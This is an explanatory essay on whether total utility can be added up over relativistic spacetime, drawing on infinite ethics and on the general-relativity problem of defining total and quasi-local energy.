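# Can utility be added up over all of spacetime?

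## What it means to add up utility over spacetime

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could go, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Many familiar utility functions assign an amount of good to each life, moment or place and add those amounts up. The standard example is classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness. Such a sum needs a definite collection of things to sum over, and modern physics makes that collection hard to specify. In relativity, observers can disagree about which events are happening now, and current cosmology suggests that the universe is infinite. Philosophers and economists therefore disagree about whether the total utility of the universe is a well-defined quantity.

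*Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an agent who is instructed to maximise total happiness and must decide whether to switch on two brain implants. One gives its wearer a burst of euphoria every second, starting after ten minutes. The other gives equally strong bursts of discomfort on the same schedule. If the two wearers lie side by side, the bursts cancel. Suppose instead that the wearers are on spaceships passing each other at about 87 per cent of the speed of light, and that the agent switches on both implants as the ships pass. At that speed, each crew finds that the other ship's clocks run at half the normal rate. After 30 minutes on the ship with the euphoria implant, that implant has fired about 1,200 times. By that crew's reckoning, only 15 minutes have passed on the other ship, whose implant has fired about 300 times, so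 the running total is +900. After 30 minutes on the other ship, its crew reasons in the same way and gets −900.

Neither crew has made a mistake. How much happiness there has been so far depends on whose clocks an agent uses. The essay's author took this as a reason to believe in a hidden "true" state of rest. One reader replied that the conflict disappears if both implants last equally long by their wearers' own clocks. If each fires 3,000 times and stops, every observer counts 3,000 bursts of each kind, and the total is zero.

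### Additive utility functions

Let W stand for a complete outcome, meaning a whole history of the world. An agent with utility function U prefers outcome A to outcome B exactly when U(A) is greater than U(B), and under uncertainty it prefers the option with the higher expected value of U. An additive utility function has the form

U = Σ uᵢ = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …

where i runs over separate lives, moments or places, and each uᵢ depends only on what happens at i.

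Total utilitarianism is one member of this family. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, also include critical-level theories, which subtract a fixed threshold from each life's well-being before adding, and prioritarian theories, which give extra weight to gains for the badly off. Suppose three lives have well-being 1, 4 and 9. The plain total is 14. With a critical level of 2, the total is 8, and a prioritarian who adds square roots gets 6. Each theory assigns a value to each life and then adds those values, so any trouble with adding over spacetime affects all three.

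Under average utilitarianism, by contrast, a life's contribution depends on everyone else. The average of the three lives is about 4.7, and a fourth life at 4 lowers it to 4.5, although the same life would raise the average in a less happy world. *Average utilitarianism is non-local*, a short forum post, points out that on this view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how many aliens live a billion light-years away and how happy they are.

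To connect value with physics, one has to say where in spacetime the value is located. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson assigns each point of spacetime a real number, the value of whatever happens there. The value of a stubbed toe belongs at the time and place of the stubbing. The value of a whole life could be placed at the point of birth, or one could split the life into shorter episodes. Wilkinson also allows a version in which each point has a value density, an amount of value per unit of spacetime volume, and an integral replaces the sum.

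### A total at one time and a total over all time

"Total happiness" can mean the rate at which happiness is produced at one time or the amount produced over a period. If a town has 100 people, and each enjoys one unit of happiness per year for ten years, the town produces 100 units per year at any one time and 1,000 units over its whole history. *Timeline utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same distinction between adding up utility for the next moment and adding it up over a period, and a person could hold different views about the two.

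In everyday life the distinction matters little, because the second total is just the first one accumulated from moment to moment. In relativity, the first total requires a choice of which distant events count as simultaneous. The second does not obviously require this choice, because it includes every event, and the order in which an observer dates them need not matter. The running total in the implant case covers many moments but stops at a "now", so it also depends on the observer.

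### The physics the question needs

An event is a single moment at a single place, such as one tick of one clock. A worldline is the path that a lasting thing takes through spacetime. In a diagram where the bedroom is at rest, a sleeper's worldline runs straight along the time direction, while a commuter's tilts one way on the trip to work and the other way on the trip home. Proper time is the time a clock records as it travels along a worldline.

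Observers in relative motion disagree about how far apart two events are in space and about how far apart they are in time. They agree on the interval, which in one dimension of space is

s² = Δx² − Δt²

in units where the speed of light c equals 1, for instance years and light-years. Say a traveller reaches a station 3 light-years away after 5 years by Earth's clocks. Then s² = 9 − 25 = −16. For the traveller, departure and arrival both happen in the cabin, so Δx is zero, and since s² must again be −16, the trip takes 4 years. That is the proper time of the journey. A traveller who comes back at the same speed has aged 8 years while a sibling at home has aged 10. If each enjoys one unit of happiness per year of their own life, the trip has contributed 8 units and the stay at home 10, and no observer will dispute either figure.

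Pairs of events fall into three kinds, depending on the sign of the interval s². When s² is negative, something slower than light can travel from one event to the other, and all observers agree on which comes first. When s² is zero, only light can make the trip, and when s² is positive, nothing can. The events that a signal sent from here and now could reach, at or below light speed, form the causal future, also called the future light cone. Events at a star four light-years away lie outside it if they happen within the next four years, so nothing anyone on Earth does today can affect them. Wilkinson uses this to narrow the moral problem to comparing outcomes that differ inside the agent's own causal future.

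Events with a positive interval between them have no agreed order, which is called the relativity of simultaneity. In Newton's physics, "all of space at a single moment" meant the same thing for everyone. Carroll (1997) explains in *Lecture Notes on General Relativity* that in relativity the split of spacetime into space and time is a choice made for convenience. The effect grows with distance. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and a person who strolls towards it and a person who sits on a bench disagree by about four days over what is happening there now. If a civilisation in Andromeda dies out during those four days, one of them includes it in the total happiness of the present moment and the other does not. A comment on *timeline utilitarianism* points out that if each person used their own "now", two people with the same moral views and the same facts could disagree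 about what is right only because they picked different reference frames.

So far spacetime has been flat. In general relativity matter and energy curve it, and clocks show the curvature: one at sea level runs slightly slower than one on a mountain. No single formula like s² = Δx² − Δt² then holds over long distances. Its place is taken by the metric, a set of numbers g_μν at each event that fixes the interval between that event and its close neighbours:

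ds² = g_μν dx^μ dx^ν

The repeated indices μ and ν are summed over time and the three directions of space. Adding up these small steps along a worldline gives its proper time. Close to any one event, spacetime still looks flat.

The metric also fixes volumes, and an integral of value density needs those. The surface of the Earth has the same problem in two dimensions. One degree of latitude by one degree of longitude covers half as much ground at 60° north as at the equator, so anyone who adds up forest cover square by square on such a grid must multiply by a correction factor. In spacetime the factor is √−g, where g is the determinant of the metric (a negative number, hence the minus sign). Carroll shows that the corrected volume element √−g d⁴x is invariant: it comes out the same in every coordinate system. With v for the value density, the total over a region is

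U = ∫ v √−g d⁴x.

One can check this by hand in flat spacetime. For example, a box might be one metre long and exist for one year as measured at rest. An observer moving along its length at 60 per cent of light speed would measure 0.8 metres and 1.25 years. Length times duration is the same in both cases, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

Cosmologists describe the universe as a whole with one family of metrics, the Robertson–Walker metrics. They assume that on the largest scales space looks the same at every place and in every direction. In the version with flat space,

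ds² = −dt² + a(t)² (dx² + dy² + dz²)

where the scale factor a(t) gives the size of space at time t. If a doubles, the distance between two far-apart galaxies doubles and the volume of the region around them grows eightfold; the factor √−g is here just a³. This model comes with a natural foliation, a division of spacetime into successive slices that each count as "all of space at one time". Only observers who move along with the expansion see the universe as equal in all directions, and Earth is not quite one of them: the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, looks slightly warmer on one side of the sky. The foliation therefore reflects how matter happens to be spread out. The laws of relativity do not single it out. Nor does flatness settle the size of space, since Carroll notes that a flat space may be endless or may close up on itself like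 a torus.

The long-run future of the universe depends on dark energy, the unknown ingredient that makes its expansion speed up. If the density of dark energy stays constant, matter thins out until dark energy dominates, and a(t) grows exponentially, with distances eventually doubling about every 12 billion years at the measured density. The limit is de Sitter space, an empty, exponentially expanding spacetime. Whether dark energy is constant is still an open question. Berkeley Lab (2025) reported hints that its influence changes over time, based on the largest three-dimensional map of the universe then made. The Niels Bohr Institute's *A new model for dark energy rewrites the fate of the Universe* (2026) describes a further challenge to the constant-density model from six years of Dark Energy Survey data. A member of the mapping project explains in UKRI's *DESI results suggest dark energy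 may evolve over time* that the expansion would accelerate forever if dark energy is constant, but that the fate of the universe is less certain if it changes.

### Two separate questions

Debates about total utility often conflate the question of whether all observers get the same sum with the question of whether the sum is finite. A case from Cain (1995), in *Infinite Utility*, helps to distinguish them.

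One way to set it up is with two people at rest, two light-years apart. The first has one good experience a year, worth +1. The second has one bad experience a year, worth −½ the first time and −1 each time after. For an observer at rest with them, each good experience coincides with a bad one, so the running total rises to +½ in the first year and stays there. A second observer flies at half the speed of light in the direction from the first person to the second. For this observer, the first bad experience happens before any good one, and each good experience coincides with the next bad one, so the running total drops to −½ and stays there. Cain was criticizing the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's proposal that an action is better if its running total moves ahead at some time and remains ahead. Cain concluded that under this rule, whether an action is right or wrong depends on the reference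 frame.

If both lives end after 50 experiences each, the moving observer sees one last good experience with no bad one to offset it, and the total rises from −½ to +½. Both observers then reach the same total, even though they disagree about the order of events, because a finite sum does not depend on order. If the lives never end, that last unmatched experience never comes, and the observers permanently disagree about the total.

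Whether a total is finite and whether all observers agree on it are separate questions. A running total may be finite and still differ between observers, while the number of happy lives in an endless universe may be infinite for every observer. Bostrom points out in *Infinite Ethics* that if the total is infinite, no finite good deed changes it.

There are several proposed answers to these two questions. One is that there is no such total, just as general relativity does not, in general, define a total energy for the universe. Another is that there is a total on which all observers agree, because they can add value with the invariant volume element or along each person's own worldline. For an infinite universe, Wilkinson gives up the single total but still compares outcomes by their sums over ever larger regions of spacetime. Pivato, in *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime*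 (2023), ranks outcomes by long-run averages and requires the result to be the same whatever the observer's position and velocity. Others extend arithmetic so that infinite totals can differ in size. The last answer is that an agent's utility function need not be a sum over spacetime.

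## The argument from energy: a total that general relativity does not define

The idea of adding up happiness over all times and places took its mathematical form from physics. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist F. Y. Edgeworth made the goal of ethics the greatest sum of pleasure over all time and all sentient beings. He modelled this sum on the way a physicist can describe a machine by adding the energies of its moving parts at each instant and accumulating the result over time. His unit was one just-noticeable increment of pleasure, felt by one person for one unit of time. He expected trouble with measuring intensity, but he thought a census could count the people. Writing 24 years before Einstein published special relativity, he considered measuring time "an affair of clockwork".

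*A Formula for Fun*, a post on LessWrong, still uses this picture. It describes good experience as a field spread over every being, place and moment, and lists adding up the whole field as the most obvious way to get a single number from it.

A sceptic about total utility can argue from the fact that general relativity defines no total energy for most spacetimes. Energy had been the best example of a quantity that is located in particular places and adds up to a total for the world. Physicists could measure it and had good evidence that the total stayed constant. If the assumption that such a total exists failed for energy, the sceptic argues, nobody should take it for granted for happiness, which has no agreed unit and no conservation law. On this view, the burden of proof lies with anyone who writes Σuᵢ for the whole universe.

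The argument has no well-known defender. Philip Mirowski comes close in *More Heat than Light* (1989), a history of economics. Mirowski argued that economists of the 1870s copied the equations of energy physics, replaced "energy" with "utility", and then ignored later physics, including relativity. But Mirowski was criticising the modern theory of prices, not the sum of happiness over spacetime. Hands (1992), in *More Light and Less Heat*, accepted most of this history but denied that it discredits economics, since energy was only one of several metaphors that shaped the field. Likewise, Edgeworth's admiration for mechanics does not make a sum of happiness ill-defined. The sceptic needs the further premise that whatever leaves total energy undefined in general relativity would also leave total utility undefined.

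### Time symmetry and the local law

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that symmetries give rise to conserved quantities. If the laws that govern a system are the same at all times, they define a quantity, the energy, that never changes. If gravity were instead 10 per cent weaker on Tuesdays, lifting a 10-kilogram weight by 10 metres would take about 880 joules that day and about 980 on any other. Anyone could then lift the weight on Tuesday, drop it on Wednesday and gain about 100 joules a week from nothing. Aoki (2025), in *Is energy conserved in general relativity?*, points out that a curved spacetime can itself change with time, and that there is then no reason to expect the total energy to stay constant.

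A conservation law does survive at each point. The stress-energy tensor T^{μν} records how much energy and momentum there is at an event and how they flow, and it obeys

∇_μ T^{μν} = 0.

In flat spacetime with ordinary coordinates, this becomes ∂_μ T^{μν} = 0, which means that the energy in any box changes only by what flows through the walls. In the sum over all boxes, the flows across shared walls cancel, so the total energy in space stays constant as long as none escapes at the outer edge.

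In curved spacetime the symbol ∇ contains an extra term. Written out, the law is

∂_μ(√−g T^{μν}) = −√−g Γ^ν_{μλ} T^{μλ}

where the numbers Γ describe how the coordinate directions change from one event to the next. The right-hand side acts as a source or a drain, so the flows no longer account for every change in the boxes.

The extra term reflects a problem with addition. An object's energy and momentum together form a vector in spacetime, an arrow with one component along time and three along space. To add arrows at different places, one must first bring them to the same place without turning them, and on a curved surface the result depends on the route. Suppose a traveller stands where the Greenwich meridian crosses the equator and holds an arrow of length 1 that points north. If she carries it straight to the North Pole, it ends up pointing along the 180° meridian. If she first goes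 a quarter of the way round the equator, with the arrow still pointing north, and then heads for the pole, it ends up at right angles to that meridian. If a second arrow of length 1 already lies at the pole, pointing along the 180° meridian, the two add up to length 2 by the direct route and about 1.4 by the detour. Energy has this problem because it is one component of such an arrow, whereas utility is usually taken to be a plain number with no direction.

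A symmetry of spacetime makes the sum possible again. A Killing vector ξ marks a direction in which one can shift all of spacetime without altering any distance or duration. Near a star that never changes, for example, a shift of one hour into the future makes no difference. In symbols, a Killing vector satisfies

∇_μ ξ_ν + ∇_ν ξ_μ = 0.

Multiplying the stress-energy tensor by ξ gives a current J^μ = T^{μν} ξ_ν, and

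∇_μ J^μ = (∇_μ T^{μν}) ξ_ν + T^{μν} ∇_μ ξ_ν = 0.

The term with ∇_μ T^{μν} is zero by the local law. In the other term, T^{μν} is symmetric in μ and ν, so only the symmetric part of ∇_μ ξ_ν contributes, and that part is zero for a Killing vector. Since ∇_μ J^μ is a single number at each event, adding it up doesn't require carrying vectors from one event to another. The flows between neighbouring boxes cancel as they did in flat spacetime, and if ξ points along time, the total of J over all of space is a conserved energy.

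Most spacetimes have no Killing vector. The total can still be constant by coincidence. For example, Aoki describes a model of a collapsing star in which T^{μν} ∇_μ ξ_ν is zero although there is no symmetry.

### Energy in an expanding universe

The expansion of the universe breaks the time symmetry, and one can work out the effect exactly. A comoving volume is a region that grows with the expansion, so that the same galaxies stay inside it. If V is its size when the scale factor a equals 1, and ρ is the energy density, it contains the energy E = V a³ρ. With P for the pressure and a dot for the rate of change, the local law becomes

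ρ̇ = −3 (ȧ/a)(ρ + P).

Aoki puts this into the rate of change of E and gets

dE/dt = −3V a² ȧ P.

Whether the energy changes as space expands depends only on the pressure. Slow-moving matter such as stars and gas has almost no pressure, so its energy stays nearly constant. Radiation has P = ρ/3, so dE/dt = −(ȧ/a)E, and its energy falls as 1/a. Vacuum energy, the simplest candidate for dark energy, has a negative pressure, P = −ρ. Its density is constant, so its energy grows in proportion to the volume, as a³.

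| Contents of the comoving volume | Pressure | Energy varies as | 100 units, after a doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving matter | 0 | constant | 100 |
| Radiation | ρ/3 | 1/a | 50 |
| Vacuum energy | −ρ | a³ | 800 |

Distances in the universe have doubled many times since the cosmic microwave background was emitted. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, puts its redshift at about 1,090, which means that distances and wavelengths have stretched by about that factor. A photon's energy is inversely proportional to its wavelength, so each of these photons now has about 1/1,090 of its original energy. Over the same period, the vacuum energy in a comoving volume has grown about 1.3 billion times, if its density is constant.

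Gas that pushes a piston outwards also loses energy, and that energy goes into whatever the piston moves. Aoki uses this comparison, but the universe has no such object to receive the energy. According to *What is energy* (2020), a physics blog post, the photons' energy "goes nowhere". Davis argues instead that energy is conserved at every point, and that redshifted photons have less energy on arrival because the observers who receive them are moving away. Similarly, a ball hits the back of a departing train more softly than it would hit the station wall, although it lost no energy on the way.

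These numbers support the sceptic less than they seem to, because a quantity can have a total without being conserved. Nobody expects happiness to be conserved, since a good meal adds some without reducing it elsewhere. Each figure in the table is also a total, for one comoving volume on one slice of the cosmic foliation. The choice of slices is a more serious problem. Aoki notes that the energy of matter generally depends on it, as the running total of happiness did in the case of the two spaceships. But a total over all of time needs no slices, so the sceptic must find a place where energy has no value at all.

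### Why gravity's own energy has no density

In general relativity, conservation cannot be rescued by assigning the gravitational field an energy density that depends on its strength at each point, although this works in Newton's theory. *Concerning Energy* (2019) traces the failure to the equivalence principle, by which a suitable choice of coordinates makes gravity disappear in any small enough region. A person in a freely falling lift floats, while someone on the ground finds gravity at full strength in the same place. If the energy density depended on the strength of the field, they would disagree about whether there was any energy there. Such an energy density could not be described by a tensor, because a tensor that is zero at a point for one observer is zero there for everyone.

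Einstein accepted a quantity that depends on the coordinates. To the stress-energy of matter he added a pseudotensor t for the gravitational field, which he constructed so that

∂_μ [√−g (T^μ_ν + t^μ_ν)] = 0.

This has the same form as the law in flat spacetime, so it gives a constant total for a suitably isolated system. But in polar coordinates, t assigns energy even to empty flat space. Einstein complained that nearly all his colleagues objected to his definition, according to the Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume 7*. *Gauge-Invariant Localization of Infinitely Many Gravitational Energies* (2009) defends pseudotensors by arguing that the critics wrongly assume a single gravitational energy, when there are infinitely many. That may satisfy a physicist who wants a conservation law, but an agent who has to maximise a total would still not know which one to maximise.

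Aoki objects that the conservation of pseudotensors is trivial. By another of Noether's theorems, it holds by construction, whatever the gravitational field does. One can also write these energies as integrals over a boundary. A closed universe has no boundary, so its total energy is zero whatever it contains. A utility function built this way would give a closed universe full of happy people the same score as one full of torture.

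The philosopher Erik Curiel proved in 2019 that no better formula is available. Ferreiro and Cavallaro (2026), in *When quantum field theory kicks in*, set out the proof in steps. A stress-energy tensor for gravity should depend on curvature by the same recipe in every spacetime. It should also be symmetric, like the tensor for matter, and have the same physical dimension. These requirements leave only the combinations

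a R_μν + b R g_μν

where R_μν and R are partial summaries of the curvature and a and b are constants. Where there is no matter, the tensor should obey the local conservation law, and this leaves only multiples of R_μν − ½ R g_μν. By Einstein's equation, that expression is proportional to the stress-energy of matter, so it is zero wherever there is no matter. Yet the empty space around a star is curved, and so is empty space while a gravitational wave passes through it. If gravity has energy, it should have some there, and the only remaining candidate gives none.

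### Isolated systems

A total energy can sometimes be defined without an energy density. *Some Remarks on Wang-Yau Quasi-Local Mass* (Zhao, Andersson and Yau, 2024) describes two such totals that physicists regard as well-defined, the ADM mass and the Bondi mass. Both apply to asymptotically flat spacetimes, where curvature fades with distance, as it would around a lone star in an otherwise empty universe. Far from the star, spacetime has almost the same symmetries as flat spacetime, including the symmetry in time that a conserved energy requires.

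The ADM mass takes its name from Arnowitt, Deser and Misner. In units where the speed of light and Newton's constant equal 1, it is

M = (1/16π) ∮ (∂_j g_ij − ∂_i g_jj) ν^i dS

where the integral runs over a sphere that grows without limit and ν points outwards. The bracket measures how quickly the geometry of space approaches flatness. For a single star it shrinks as 1/r², while the area of the sphere grows as r², so the result settles at a fixed number, the mass of the star. The calculation never adds up contributions from inside the sphere. Astronomers weigh the Sun in a similar way, from the orbits of its planets.

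The Bondi mass leaves out radiation that has escaped. In 2015 detectors recorded gravitational waves from the merger of two black holes. They had masses of about 36 and 29 solar masses, and the black hole they formed had about 62. If the pair had been alone in the universe, its ADM mass would have stayed at about 65 solar masses, while its Bondi mass would have dropped from about 65 to 62 as the waves left.

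Even a single unchanging star has more than one total energy. When Aoki uses the Killing vector to add up the energy of the star's matter, the result is smaller than the mass a distant observer measures. In weak gravity, the difference equals the Newtonian gravitational potential energy. For a star of uniform density, it can reach 68 per cent of the mass. Textbooks disagree about what the difference means.

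Our universe has galaxies in every direction as far as we can observe, so it has no distant flat region in which to place the sphere. Physicists can still treat a star or a galaxy as isolated, or assign a quasi-local mass to the inside of a closed surface. A sceptic could likewise accept utility totals for bounded systems but not for the whole universe.

### Is energy not conserved, or not defined?

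Physicists and philosophers who accept the same equations still disagree about how to describe them. Much of the dispute concerns the Hulse–Taylor pulsar, a pair of neutron stars whose orbit is slowly shrinking. The usual explanation is that gravitational waves carry energy away. *Not Quite Killing It* (2025), a paper in the philosophy of physics, argues that this explanation relies on a global conservation law, because the waves have no energy at a point. It argues that such a law requires a symmetry of the whole spacetime, or at least of its distant regions. It also discusses Patrick Duerr's view that gravitational energy is useful but not essential for explaining the orbit.

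Aoki goes further and holds that Einstein's equations make the orbit shrink and that the energy the stars lose does not have to go anywhere. Energy conservation does not forbid a star from forming out of empty curved space on either view. On the usual view, the energy of the gravitational field could turn into matter, and on Aoki's, the total energy need not stay constant. Aoki still argues that a star is unlikely to form this way, because another quantity is conserved. That quantity weights the energy density by a factor ζ that varies from event to event. In an expanding universe full of radiation, ζ grows in proportion to a and exactly offsets the redshift. If the proposal is right, a spacetime without a conserved energy can still have a conserved total of another kind.

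*Energy as a Primitive Ontology for the Physical World* (2025) treats the missing conservation law as a limitation of general relativity that a quantum theory of gravity may one day remove. In *Energy Conservation and Cosmological Redshift from the Brown–York Quasi-Local Energy*, Schmekel (2020) argues that the redshift is compatible with energy conservation if one uses the energy of finite regions.

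Ferreiro and Cavallaro think that quantum theory makes the question harder. A direct calculation of a quantum field's energy density gives an infinite answer, and physicists remove the infinite part by renormalisation. In curved spacetime, this leaves a term that depends only on the geometry and counts towards the total stress-energy. Separating gravity's share from the rest requires choosing a vacuum state, and most spacetimes do not single one out. They conclude that if gravitational energy is meaningless, so is the energy of quantum fields, and that if both are meaningful, there is as much reason to classify spacetime geometry as matter as there is for any field.

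If total energy has a definite value that changes, as Aoki holds, the comparison with energy gives no reason to doubt that utility has a total. If total energy is undefined because gravitational energy has no location, the comparison casts doubt only on totals of goods that are equally hard to locate. It does not extend to harms like a toothache, which occurs at a particular place and time. The analogy therefore justifies asking for proof that the sum exists, but it does not show that there is no sum.

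Edgeworth himself compared accumulated pleasure to action rather than energy. In his day, action meant energy added up over time. Physicists now define the action of a field as an integral over spacetime with the volume element √−g d⁴x, and Ferreiro and Cavallaro begin their calculation with such an action. All observers get the same value for it over any finite region where the field is well-behaved.

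## Quasi-local mass: assigning energy to a finite region

General relativity has no energy density for gravity, but a finite region can still have a definite energy if that energy depends only on the region's surface. Newton's theory shows how this can work. Frenck, Hanke and Hirsch (2026), in *Surgery and total mean curvature*, give two formulas for the Newtonian mass of a region:

m = ∫ ρ dV = (1/4π) ∮ ∂_ν Φ dA

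The first integral adds up the density ρ everywhere inside the surface. The second uses only the strength of gravity at the surface, which is the outward rate of change of the potential Φ. In units where G = c = 1, a planet of mass M and radius r has surface gravity M/r². Multiplying this by the area 4πr² and dividing by 4π gives M.

In general relativity, the first formula cannot include gravity's own energy, so physicists look for a counterpart to the second. This counterpart, called a quasi-local mass, would assign an energy or mass to the region inside a closed surface. In 1982 the physicist Roger Penrose put this search first on a list of open problems in general relativity, and the problem is still open. *Gravitational Energy for GR and Poincare Gauge Theories* (2015) quotes a review that calls the state of the art "typically postmodern", because physicists had several promising formulas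 but no agreement on how to judge them.

### What a good definition should satisfy

*Properties of Quasi-local mass in binary black hole mergers* (Pook-Kolb, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists some minimal requirements for a quasi-local mass. It should be zero for surfaces in flat spacetime and never negative in curved spacetime. For ever larger spheres around an isolated system, it should approach the ADM mass, or the Bondi mass if the spheres follow the outgoing light. On a black hole's horizon, it should be at least √(A/16π), where A is the horizon's area. For a black hole of mass M without spin or charge, A = 16πM², so the lower bound is M.

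Mass is usually required to be non-negative only when matter satisfies the dominant energy condition, which excludes negative energy density and energy that flows faster than light. Some lists of requirements also include monotonicity, meaning that a larger region never has less mass than a smaller region inside it.

These requirements do not single out one formula. *Quasi-Local Gravitational Energy* reports Göran Bergqvist's proof that infinitely many definitions satisfy one such list. Not everyone accepts the requirements, either. *Energy-Momentum (Quasi-)Localization for Gravitating Systems* points out that energy cannot always be positive in a closed universe, whose total energy is zero. *Quasi-local energy for cosmological models* (2007) keeps a formula that fails two criteria on a well-known list and proposes changing one of them.

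### Misner–Sharp and Hawking

The Misner–Sharp mass applies to spherically symmetric spacetimes, such as the surroundings of a non-rotating star. A sphere's radius r is the number for which its area equals 4πr². The mass inside is

m = (r/2)(1 − |∇r|²)

where |∇r|² depends on how quickly r changes from one event to the next. It equals 1 in flat spacetime, so the mass there is zero. Around a black hole, it equals 1 − 2M/r, and the mass is M at every radius. *Quasi-local Hamiltonian for generalized Kerr-Schild black holes in the Iyer-Wald formalism* (2026) singles this definition out for its simplicity. Its main limitation is that it needs spherical symmetry.

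The Misner–Sharp mass also gives a strange result in a closed universe. Suppose that space is a three-dimensional sphere filled with evenly spread matter, and that a ball around some galaxy grows until it covers everything, like a cap on a globe that spreads from the north pole to the south pole. The ball's surface first grows and then shrinks to a point. If χ is the angle from the centre of the ball to its edge, the Misner–Sharp mass is proportional to sin³χ. A ball that reaches 30° contains about 3 per cent of the matter, and one that reaches 150° contains about 97 per cent, yet both have the same mass. The whole universe, at 180°, has a mass of zero.

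The Hawking mass extends the idea to surfaces of other shapes. It uses the mean curvature H, the rate at which each patch of the surface grows, relative to its size, when one pushes the surface outwards. A sphere of radius r in flat space has area 4πr², which grows by 8πr per unit of distance, so H = 2/r. If space is momentarily neither expanding nor contracting, the Hawking mass is

m_H = √(A/16π) · (1 − (1/16π) ∮ H² dA).

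For a round sphere in flat space, the integral is (4/r²)(4πr²) = 16π, so the mass is zero. Near a black hole, two neighbouring spheres are further apart than their areas would suggest. The area therefore grows more slowly with distance, and

H = (2/r)√(1 − 2M/r).

The integral drops to 16π(1 − 2M/r). Since √(A/16π) = r/2, the Hawking mass is (r/2)(2M/r) = M, again at every radius.

The Hawking mass is easy to calculate, and under suitable conditions it never decreases as a surface moves outwards at speed 1/H, where H is the surface's mean curvature. Frenck and colleagues note that this works only for surfaces with the topology of a sphere, and that the Hawking mass often underestimates the true mass. It can be negative even in empty flat space. For example, a capsule made of a cylinder of radius 1 and length 6 with a half-sphere at each end has area 16π, so the square root in the formula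 equals 1. The cylinder contributes 12π to the integral of H² and the ends contribute 16π, so the Hawking mass is 1 − 28/16 = −0.75.

### Bartnik

The mathematician Robert Bartnik proposed defining a region's mass through the isolated systems that could contain it. His definition uses every outward extension of the region into a space that becomes flat far away, has no negative energy density, and has no horizon hiding the region. Each extension has an ADM mass, and the Bartnik mass is the greatest lower bound of these masses. For a sphere around a black hole of mass M, the Bartnik mass is M.

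This definition is never negative, because the ADM masses are not. It is also monotonic. Any continuation of a large region also continues the smaller regions inside it, so enlarging a region can only remove candidates and cannot reduce the lower bound. Frenck and colleagues call it perhaps the most mathematically natural proposal. However, it is very hard to calculate, because it has no closed formula, and explicit results exist only for spherical boundaries.

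### Brown–York

The physicists David Brown and James York compared the surface with a copy of itself in flat space. The copy has the same distances along the surface, but its surroundings are flat. A theorem guarantees that exactly one such copy exists, up to moving or reflecting it, if the surface is a sphere in the topological sense and curves outwards everywhere, as an egg does. With k for the mean curvature of the actual surface and k₀ for that of the copy, the Brown–York energy is

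E = (1/8π) ∮ (k₀ − k) dA.

For a sphere of radius r around a black hole, k₀ = 2/r and k = (2/r)√(1 − 2M/r). The difference is constant over the sphere, so one multiplies it by 4πr² and divides by 8π:

E(r) = r(1 − √(1 − 2M/r)).

| Radius r | Misner–Sharp and Hawking mass | Brown–York energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2M (the horizon) | M | 2M |
| 4M | M | 1.17M |
| 10M | M | 1.06M |
| 100M | M | 1.005M |
| Infinity | M | M |

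The Brown–York energy E falls as the region grows, so it is not monotonic in the sense of never decreasing. It drops by 0.83M between the horizon and r = 4M, although the space between them is empty. Newtonian gravity suggests an explanation. Far from the hole, E is approximately M + M²/2r, and the Newtonian gravitational field outside radius r has an energy of −M²/2r. This negative energy cancels the excess inside, leaving a total of M.

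A charged black hole complicates the idea that the Hawking mass leaves out the energy of the field and the Brown–York energy includes it. *A proposal of quasi-local mass for 2-surfaces of timelike mean curvature* (Zhao, Yau and Andersson, 2024) gives the formula for a hole of charge Q, which replaces 1 − 2M/r under the square root with 1 − 2M/r + Q²/r². If the hole has the largest possible charge, Q = M, the square root simplifies to 1 − M/r, and the Brown–York energy is M at every radius. The Hawking mass now varies instead, rising as M − M²/2r from M/2 at the horizon to M at infinity. The two definitions agree at infinity with or without charge, but no fixed correction turns one into the other.

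The Brown–York energy also depends on how one fills the surface. Take a round sphere of radius 4 in empty flat spacetime. Filled with ordinary flat space, it has zero energy. One can also fill it with a slice that bends in time, so that it passes through later events towards the centre. If the time on the slice changes by 0.6 units per unit of distance at the edge, the mean curvature there is

k = (2/r)/√(1 − 0.36) = 2.5/r.

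The Brown–York energy is then 4(1 − 1.25) = −1. The surface and the spacetime are the same as before.

### Positive mass in flat spacetime

Melissa Liu and Shing-Tung Yau removed the dependence on the slice. They replaced k with |H|, where

|H|² = k² − p²

and p is the rate at which the area grows when the surface moves forwards in time, at right angles to the slice. On the bent slice, k is 2.5/r and p has size 1.5/r, so |H| = 2/r and the mass is zero, as it should be. *Area-constrained Willmore surfaces in Lorentzian manifolds* (2026) sets out the theorem that supports this definition. If the region satisfies the dominant energy condition and its surface meets certain curvature conditions, the Liu–Yau mass is never negative, and it is zero only if the region could be a slice of flat spacetime.

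Unfortunately, the converse is false: a surface in flat spacetime can have a positive Liu–Yau mass. One example starts with a flash of light that spreads from a point in all directions. Choose one event on each ray, earlier on some rays and later on others, so that the events form a smooth closed surface. Let its copy in ordinary flat space have principal curvatures κ₁ and κ₂, the largest and smallest rates at which it bends at a point. Then

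k₀ = κ₁ + κ₂ and |H| = 2√(κ₁κ₂).

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only if the numbers are equal. Where the curvatures are 1 and 4, for example, k₀ is 5 but |H| is 4. The mass is therefore positive unless the copy is a round sphere. The Brown–York energy has the same positive value if one fills the surface with a slice on which p is zero at the edge.

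Mondal and Yau (2026) call this kind of positivity excessively strong in *Compact Proof of the Positivity of Quasi-Local Masses*. They attribute it to missing information about momentum, meaning how the surface sits in time as well as in space. The copy lies in a flat space at a single moment, whereas the points of the original surface lie at different times.

Mu-Tao Wang and Yau therefore placed the copy in flat spacetime, where its points can also lie at different times. Such copies are far from unique. For each copy and each observer in flat spacetime, the energy is

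E = (1/8π) ∮ (𝓗₀ − 𝓗) dA

where 𝓗₀ and 𝓗 are mean curvatures that take the observer's motion into account. To compare like with like, one needs a matching observer at the actual surface. As Zhao and colleagues explain, Wang and Yau choose the one for whom the surface expands at the same rate as the copy does for the observer in flat spacetime. The Wang–Yau mass is the lowest energy over all admissible choices, just as a particle's rest mass is the lowest energy that any observer finds for it.

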